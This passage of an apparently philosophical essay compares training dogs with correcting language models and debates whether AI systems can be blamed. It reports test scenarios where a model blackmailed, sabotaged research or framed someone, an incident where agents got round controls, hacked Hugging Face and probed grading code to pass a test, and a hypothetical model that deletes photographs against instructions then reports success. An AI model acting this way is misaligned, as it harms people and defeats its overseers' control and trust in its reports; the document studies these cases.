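Explanations may still be useful in training. Kutasov and colleagues compared training on right conduct with training on right conduct plus reasons, in scenarios where Claude Sonnet 4 could reach its goal unethically. Before the extra training, it did so 22 per cent of the time on average across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to act unethically in very similar scenarios, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

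They then produced new examples by giving the assistant extra instructions, which they removed before training. The assistant acted the same way in these examples, but more often discussed its values and why it was declining. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

In a third set of examples, the user faced the dilemma instead of the assistant, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this material worked about as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the scenarios that resembled the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5. It had learned a narrower lesson, like a dog that has learned to leave the chops alone in only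 one kitchen.

A company ran these tests on its own models, and the improved examples may have differed in more than their reasons. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's document on its values. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent. The unrewritten answers also came from an assistant instructed to follow the document, so presumably they gave some reasons too. Either the quality of the reasons matters a great deal or the rewriting improved something else.

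Explaining something to a child also differs from training a model on explanations. When Jefferson explains to little Jane why kicking is wrong, she hopes that Jane will take it in. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to write answers that explain why conduct is wrong. The nearest human practice is perhaps making a child write essays on the subject, which can improve the child's behavior, though not always by convincing the child. Still, the reasons changed what the model did in situations that the examples did not cover, and no one has a way to add reasons to a dog's training.

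### OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident

One case shows how much of correcting an AI system lies outside its training. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. The agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly looking for ways to pass their test. Many already had the answers but carried on because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got them, although OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

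OpenAI thinks training contributed to its agents' hack of Hugging Face. During one training run, the main model increasingly probed the systems around it for hidden files and grading code, and the training rewarded this, much as getting the chops rewards a dog for stealing them. OpenAI also believes that the agents began passing messages without permission because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks. These claims come from OpenAI's analysis of its own records, so an outside check would be useful. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, did investigate. The training had begun in May, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

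An owner whose dog keeps stealing chops can train the dog, shut the kitchen door, or stop leaving chops on the table. OpenAI's measures fall into similar groups.

Some measures change the system itself. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that score how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward the model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. New training tasks are supposed to teach models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them, and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists work on the first stage of training, when a model learns from text.

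Other measures change the system's surroundings. OpenAI is isolating the computers on which models run code, cutting riskier work off from the internet and restricting access to the weights. It now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models when they use tools in training and tests. These measures limit what a model can do, or how long it can act unnoticed, but they don't reduce its tendency to try.

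The remaining measures change what people at OpenAI do. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the warning did not reach the leaders who later handled the first security problem. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise an alarm and who can stop a training run. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company also paused some reinforcement learning and moved staff to safety work.

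The instructions a model receives before it starts work are hard to place in these groups, because they affect its behavior without changing its weights. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for its new training, much of which was still under way.

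### Dog and model side by side

The entries for the dog come from the experiments with swats, treats and forbidden food.

| | Dog | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A swat, a treat or a tone of voice, which the dog dislikes or enjoys | In training, examples or a score that software uses to change the weights; in conversation, words |
| Timing | Delays of a few seconds can spoil the lesson | A late score works as well as a prompt one, but one score for a long answer doesn't show which part earned it |
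| Memory | One scolding can affect both the present act and later ones | A telling-off lasts for the conversation, or as long as a stored note; training lasts until further training changes it |
| Transfer | Partial, and often tied to the person or place | Sometimes very wide, as from bad car advice to bank robbery, and sometimes hidden until a cue appears |
| Use of explanations | None that experiments have shown, beyond learned words and tones | Often immediate in conversation; in training, examples that give reasons can work better than conduct alone, but a model can also defend a view that fails to guide what it learns later |

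## Whether trained animals and trainable AI systems belong in one category

Some philosophers have classed dogs and robots together because people shape both to do work for them. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins argues that if technology means manipulating nature for human ends, a domesticated dog is a technology, and an intelligent and probably conscious one. He gives the example of a guide dog, where people tend to praise both the trainer and the dog. They usually think of a tool as something one person uses to help or harm another, so that only the user can earn praise. Sullins suggests that a robot with enough independence might, like the guide dog, share the credit or blame for what it does.

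Praise for a guide dog is weak evidence that the dog is responsible. "Good dog" is also a reward, so handlers would have reason to say it even if they thought the dog deserved no credit.

Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, accepts that a guide dog may be partly responsible but denies that a robot could be. In outline, she argues:

1. A dog has tendencies that people did not give it, whereas people engineer everything a machine tends to do.
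2. A being that has no tendencies of its own cannot be morally responsible.
3. So a machine cannot be morally responsible.

To support the first step, Balogh notes that dogs of the same breed behave alike even in very different homes. This is odd evidence, since breeds are largely the work of human breeders. Balogh answers that breeders and trainers can only work with existing biological material and can never erase it completely. She thinks a robot that learns from experience still learns in the way its designers set.

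Balogh's first step fits an industrial robot better than a language model. Developers choose how a model learns, but much of what it learns comes from text written by people who weren't thinking about AI, and some of its tendencies surprise everyone. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars recommended robbing a bank, which no one at OpenAI intended. Balogh also considers whether evolution "designed" dogs, and replies that a machine is exempt because someone designed it with a specific intention. By that standard, conduct that no one intended would not be exempt.

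The second step also has a problem. People did not give the rattlesnake its nature, but that does not make the snake responsible. If a company used synthetic DNA to build a puppy identical to an ordinary one, people would have no more or less reason to blame that puppy for stealing chops than to blame an ordinary one.

### Domestication, play and suffering

The comparison with dogs also suggests a way of making AI systems safe. People live safely with animals they don't consider moral agents. They bred dogs to be easy to live with, and they still train each dog to stay off the couch and leave the postman alone. The dog follows these rules without understanding their point or having any say in them. Developers could similarly aim for systems that behave reliably in a particular job, rather than for an artificial person who reflects on morality. People would set the rules and take responsibility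 for any damage, and they would ban systems that nobody could keep safely, as they ban some dangerous animals.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it assumes that AI systems will remain as dependent on human rules as dogs are. A dog can't argue against the rule about the couch, but a language model can already argue against a rule on request, sometimes well, so people can't treat its objections as they would treat whining.

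Behdadi's thesis *Nonhuman Moral Agency* (2024), which includes her paper on dogs at play, groups animals and AI systems together for almost the opposite reason. She thinks both may be moral agents because both may be able to take part in responsibility practices. She adds that people should consider the consequences of calling them moral agents before deciding whether to do so.

A language model can offer excuses, apologise and ask for another chance, so in words it takes part in these practices far better than a dog does. But it will also apologise fluently for a mistake it didn't make, whereas a dog that stops playing after being bitten hard is reacting to something that happened to it. If the consequences of calling something a moral agent matter, the answer could differ for dogs and AI systems, because the label might expose a dog to harsher punishment but help an AI system's makers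 avoid blame.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, reject the comparison, arguing that it misleads people about the moral status of humanoid robots, about legal liability, and about how the treatment of robots affects the way people treat one another. According to a summary from the University of Bergen, they accept that both animals and robots seem alien to people yet inspire attachment, can be trained, and can help or harm. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) gives the example of a sheepdog that is also a family pet, which seems rather like a companion robot. But Johnson and Verdicchio hold that robots, unlike animals, do not suffer.

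If dogs can suffer and robots can't, a dog is a moral patient in a way that a robot isn't, and this limits what anyone may do to correct the dog. The difference has much less to do with blame. The capacity to suffer isn't what exempts a dog from blame for stealing chops, since human thieves can suffer too and are still blamed. So dogs and robots could both be exempt from blame even if what people owe them differs completely.

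### What blaming an AI system could achieve

Schlick justified blame by its effect on the wrongdoer's future conduct. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) consider a longer list of blame's useful functions and ask which of them it could still serve if directed at an AI system. They argue that if it could serve enough of them, people have a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, one that other reasons may outweigh. They leave open whether any AI system is blameworthy.

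They limit the argument to systems that represent how things are, have goals, and act on the basis of both. They assume that many existing AI systems meet this condition and note that toddlers and many animals do too. The last column of the table applies their list to dogs, which they mostly don't discuss.

| What blame can do | For an AI system, according to Altehenger and Menges | For a dog |
|---|---|---|
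| Give wrongdoers what they deserve | No, because blame doesn't harm it | Blame could hurt it, but it deserves this only if it is responsible |
| Change future conduct | Possible in principle | Yes, as training |
| Start a conversation about the wrong | Yes, among people | Yes, among people |
| Protest | Yes | Yes |
| Signal the blamer's values | Yes | Yes |
| Adjust a relationship | Yes | Yes |

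Altehenger and Menges don't regret losing the first function, because they doubt that harming the guilty is ever good in itself. For the second, they imagine a system that recognises blame and either alerts a human supervisor, who reprograms it, or learns from the blame directly. They think blame could work even better on such a system than on people. A well-programmed system would not blame others in return, and it would always act on a lesson it had learned, whereas people often do what they know they shouldn't. This is too optimistic about current language models, whose bad conduct can return after retraining when a prompt resembles the old training.

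The next three functions don't require the target to understand anything. People still discuss the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders and Nazis, which helps the living think about right and wrong. Similarly, pedestrians can protest against a self-driving car that puts speed before their safety. This makes clear, to themselves and others, that their safety matters, even if the car never registers the protest.

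Blame could serve these functions with almost any target. A father who shouts at a broken traffic light outside a school shows people nearby that he cares about children's safety. The overextension objection therefore applies here too, because usefulness to bystanders is no better than correctability at picking out whom to blame. Altehenger and Menges exclude the traffic light by requiring that a target have goals and representations, but nothing about protest or signalling explains why those should matter.

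For the last function, Altehenger and Menges draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone means recognising that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitude to them accordingly. An employer whose butler plans the staff rota carelessly might give the job to someone else. If an AI system took over the rota and began to neglect it to hunt for bargains online, the employer would similarly stop relying on it. Altehenger and Menges extend this to pets, because someone whose pet has hurt them may reasonably want to spend less time with it. But people also stop relying on a dishwasher that leaves the plates dirty, and they needn't hold anything against it. Apart from the annoyance, it is hard to say how the employer's response to the neglected rota differs from this.

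Altehenger and Menges give one reason to treat dogs and AI systems differently. Blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is usually unfair because blame hurts. If blame can't hurt an AI system, this objection doesn't apply, and blaming the system may be justified even if it isn't blameworthy. Their argument supports blaming dogs less well, because the objection still applies to them, at least when the blame takes the form of an angry voice or a swat.

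### A ruthless taxi

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), Altehenger, Menges and Schulte go further and argue that some AI systems really are blameworthy. They mean this only in the sense of attributability, which doesn't imply that the system deserves punishment.

They compare two taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. In a dark, narrow lane he comes upon a man lying in the road. Turning back would take time, his passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal. It detects the same facts, calculates that running the man over is the most efficient option, and does it. Travis's act is ruthless because he is indifferent to the man's life. If Tesber is indifferent too, its act seems to express the same bad quality of will.

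One might object that Tesber isn't literally indifferent, because it can't care about anything. Altehenger and colleagues answer with Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory, on which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake, and having such a desire consists in how one learns. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella and steps back at the right moment. She smiles, and the smile strengthens whatever in him led to that step. Because his learning system treats smiles as rewards, Louis desires that people smile at him. By the same reasoning, a taxi whose learning system treats profit as a reward would desire profit.

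This theory of desire suits a taxi that keeps learning from its journeys better than it suits a language model. A dog's reward system is part of the dog and works all its life. A model's scores come from separate training software, and the model has usually stopped learning from rewards by the time people use it. On this theory, it is therefore unclear whether the model people talk to desires anything. The three philosophers also discuss a simpler theory, on which desiring a result means tending to do whatever one represents as bringing it about. A language model is more likely to meet that condition.

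Altehenger and colleagues deny that the argument makes dogs and toddlers blameworthy, though both also lack a desire to do what is right. They reply that an absence explains something only if the absent thing could easily have been there. Crops can fail because the rains didn't come, but not because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth. Tesber's engineers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people. They think a dog's biology prevents it from having such a sophisticated desire, so the lack of one doesn't explain what the dog does.

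This probably excuses the theft of the chops, because respect for property is surely beyond a dog. It works less well for a dog that bites a puppy. If other dogs care about a playmate's pain, this dog could perhaps easily have cared too, and then its indifference would help to explain the bite.

The reply also makes ruthlessness depend on how easily the taxi could have been different. If Tesber's design had made it impossible to add a concern for human life, the taxi's indifference would no longer count against it, though it would have run the man over for the same reason. A psychopath who could never have cared about others would also escape blame, but Altehenger and colleagues cite several philosophers who think psychopaths can be blameworthy in this sense. Their second reply is that it would not matter much if dogs were blameworthy, since attributability justifies only disapproval. That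 seems the better reply, and it brings them close to Delon's view of animals.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers give a robot its character, so it is no more responsible than a person whose desires someone else has manipulated. Altehenger and colleagues answer that Travis would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though that history might make it unfair to punish him. If they are right, Balogh's point that machines have no nature of their own doesn't affect attributability either.

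Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, would reject the argument at an earlier stage. She argues that existing AI systems, including language models, have no mental states and therefore can't act intentionally. If she is right, Tesber has no desires for its conduct to express. Her conclusion doesn't rest on a lack of consciousness, which she thinks moral agency doesn't require, and she allows that future systems could be moral agents. Her thesis dates from January 2025, before agents got round OpenAI's controls in July 2026. Those agents are harder to describe without mentioning goals, although that doesn't prove they had any.

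### Blame that shields the makers

Blaming an AI system can also distract people from whoever built it. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr argues that AI is a tool made by people with their own, often corporate, interests, and that the more people humanise it, the more easily its creators can dodge responsibility.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) mentions that Air Canada tried to distance itself from what its chatbot had told a customer. A ruling made the airline as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website. The paper also reviews studies in which members of the public put some of the blame for harm on the AI itself, though usually less than they would put on a human who did the same thing.

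Some of the public's reasons resemble Schlick's. In research by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, participants wanted to punish AI systems but thought that punishment would work only by reforming them, not as retribution or deterrence. Yet people don't always act on such a view. In another experiment, when a computer program split some money unfairly, participants gave up part of their own share so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

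Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming an AI system can let a guilty designer or company off too lightly. They reply that the reason to blame the system can be outweighed, and that sometimes no human is blameworthy. They also think it can be important to respond on the spot when the real culprit isn't available. If a robot waiter served white customers first, other diners might want to show solidarity with the people it had ignored. But the diners could do that by speaking to those people or to the manager, without blaming the robot.

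Comparing AI systems to dogs does not have to excuse the people who misuse them. Balogh fears that if people thought of machines as they think of dogs, someone could hijack a spouse's self-driving car, use it to kill the spouse for the life insurance, and escape punishment. But if a man sets his dog on his wife, nobody thinks the dog's part in it excuses him. The comparison is more likely to mislead people about which human to hold responsible. When a dog bites someone, people usually blame its keeper and seldom its breeder. But the company that trained an AI system often knows more about its faults than the user does and is better able to correct them. This is a good reason to share Johnson and Verdicchio's doubts about using animals as a model for legal liability.

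### Five questions

The table compares dogs and language models with things on either side of them. The child is about four years old.

| | Thermostat | Dog | Young child | Language model | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people correct it? | Only by adjusting it | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only its developers can do so lastingly for all users | Yes |
| Can correction hurt it? | No | Yes | Yes | No good evidence that it can | Yes |
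| Do emotions move it to act for others? | No | Perhaps | Sometimes | No good evidence that they do | Sometimes |
| Can it use a reason it is given? | No | No, apart from learned signals | Simple ones | Often, but unreliably | Usually |
| Can it answer for itself? | No | Not to people, perhaps a little to other dogs | A little | In words, but it is doubtful what they are worth | Usually |

The evidence that punishment hurts is stronger for dogs than for language models. A dog yelps when a collar shocks it, some puppies would starve rather than risk another swat, and dogs have nervous systems much like a human's. A language model may write that criticism is painful, but it learned to write from people who find criticism painful. It also avoids acts that its trainers have penalised, but the training rule would make those acts less likely whether or not the model felt anything unpleasant. Reports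 of pain and avoidance are therefore very weak evidence of feeling in a language model, though they are strong evidence in people. Altehenger and Menges think that current and near-future systems plausibly lack consciousness. In their paper with Schulte, they are more cautious, because nobody has settled which physical or functional properties feelings depend on.

The case that dogs feel concern for others depends on incidents like the one in Chile, where a dog dragged its companion off a highway, and a skeptic can explain most of these without such concern. Small children comfort people even when no adult has told them to, though psychologists disagree about why. Language models can do things that benefit others, and the "toxic persona" pattern that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o affects the model's behavior in some of the ways spite affects a person's. But the pattern may be closer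 to a novelist's idea of a villain than to spite, since a novelist can write cruel dialogue without feeling cruel.

The lack of emotion matters more on some theories than on others. Rowlands thinks emotions give animals their moral motives, so a model without emotions would not be a moral subject in that way. Altehenger and colleagues think good will requires only desires, and that a healthcare robot that desired to relieve suffering for its own sake would show good will even if it felt nothing.

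A language model can explain at length why stealing is wrong. A test of whether it understands should check whether the explanation affects what it does, and whether its conduct changes when the reason no longer applies. Examples that discussed reasons improved Claude's conduct even in unfamiliar situations, but GPT-4.1 sometimes reacted the same way to an instruction and its opposite.

Those results all concern training. If a user tells a model during a conversation that certain files belong to a colleague, the model will usually leave them alone and apply the point to files that nobody mentioned. No experiment has shown that a dog can use an explanation this way. The model's behavior doesn't settle whether it understands why a colleague's property matters, because a navigation app also changes its route when someone reports a closed road, without understanding why the closure matters. Semler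 argues that existing AI systems lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons, and have only minimal moral competence. Jefferson's condition, that blame can teach someone why an act was wrong, requires moral understanding, which models may lack.

Altehenger and Menges say in a footnote that language models can't explain or justify how they reached their decisions, and that it is unclear whether they can ask for forgiveness. The first point doesn't fully separate models from people, who often misreport why they acted. A clearer difference is that an adult who promises to do better can remember the promise next week, and her friends can hold her to it. A model's promise has no effect after the conversation unless someone stores it or trains on it. While the model apologises to one user, it may be making the same mistake with others. Better memory would make a model more like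 a person in this respect, but it would not show that the model meant its promise.

### The case for one category

The case for putting dogs and language models in one category can rely on the first and last rows of the table. Both learn from correction, and neither can properly answer for what it has done. On this view, people should train them, restrict what they can do, and look for a human to hold responsible. In Strawson's terms, people should take the objective attitude to both, at least where blame is concerned. The category excludes thermostats, which don't learn, and normal adults, who are accountable.

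A category can be useful even if its members differ a great deal. The law treats both a toddler and a seventeen-year-old as minors, which is convenient even though they have little in common. Putting trained animals and trainable AI systems in one category also lets people decide who should pay for a wrecked room without waiting for a theory of consciousness.

An opponent of the category can point to the three rows in between. Correction can hurt a dog, which may also care about others but can't use an explanation. A language model can often use an explanation, but there is no good evidence that it can be hurt or that it cares about others. If these entries are right, dogs and models fall short of accountability for different and partly opposite reasons, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. Dogs learn nothing from being told why stealing is wrong, but this doesn't mean that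 developers should give up on explaining things to models. Nor does the fact that harsh training wrongs a dog show that it wrongs a model.

The category may also include more than its supporters want. A baby and a spam filter that learns from the messages its users mark as junk both learn from correction, and neither can answer for what they do. Nobody should blame either of them, or treat them alike in any other respect.

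Defenders could narrow the category to things that pursue goals, which would probably exclude the spam filter. The baby would still qualify, but on Semler's view language models would not. The opponent's case also has a weakness, because two of the entries for language models record a lack of good evidence. If researchers found that penalties hurt a model, it would be much more like a dog.

### The chops and the deleted photographs

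The two sides give the same practical advice about the chops. The master should train the dog and shut the kitchen door, and if the chops belonged to a neighbour, he should pay for them. Opponents of the category can add that he should not swat the dog too hard, because it suffers, or lecture it about property, because it won't understand.

Suppose an office uses a language model to free up space on a shared drive, with instructions to delete nothing without asking. The model deletes a folder of old photographs anyway and reports that it has finished. If models belong in the same category as dogs, the office should restrict what the model can delete, the developers should correct it, and one or the other should answer for the loss, all of which seems right.

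But the comparison with the dog does not explain why the model itself is exempt from blame. "It's only a dog" works as an excuse because everyone knows roughly what dogs fail to understand. The model had its instructions in plain words and could have repeated them on request, so it doesn't seem to have misunderstood them as a dog would. If it is exempt, there must be another reason, such as that it doesn't really act or can't take a reproach as a moral reason. Someone who agrees with Altehenger and colleagues might not exempt it completely. The deletion would reflect badly on the model if it deleted the photographs because it was indifferent to what people had asked, and if its makers could easily have made it care more about those people's wishes.

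To find out, the office would need to know why the model deleted them. The instruction may have dropped out of the text the model was working from, or training may have rewarded it for finishing jobs whatever the consequences. The model will give an explanation if asked, but it might give an equally convincing one if the cause were different. An engineer can learn more by running the same job many times, with the instruction moved, reworded or repeated, to see when the deletions stop. Nobody can rerun the theft this way with the dog, because it remembers the first one.

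The same engineer could penalise the model for a thousand deletions in an afternoon. She would have to check that the penalties hadn't changed how it behaved on other tasks, but as far as anyone can tell this would not be cruel, whereas swatting a dog a thousand times would be, even if it worked. The two cases also differ when the accusation is false. If the master swats the dog for eating the chops when his son ate them, he wrongs the dog, but if the office scolds the model for deleting the photographs when a colleague deleted them, it has no clear reason to apologise to the model.
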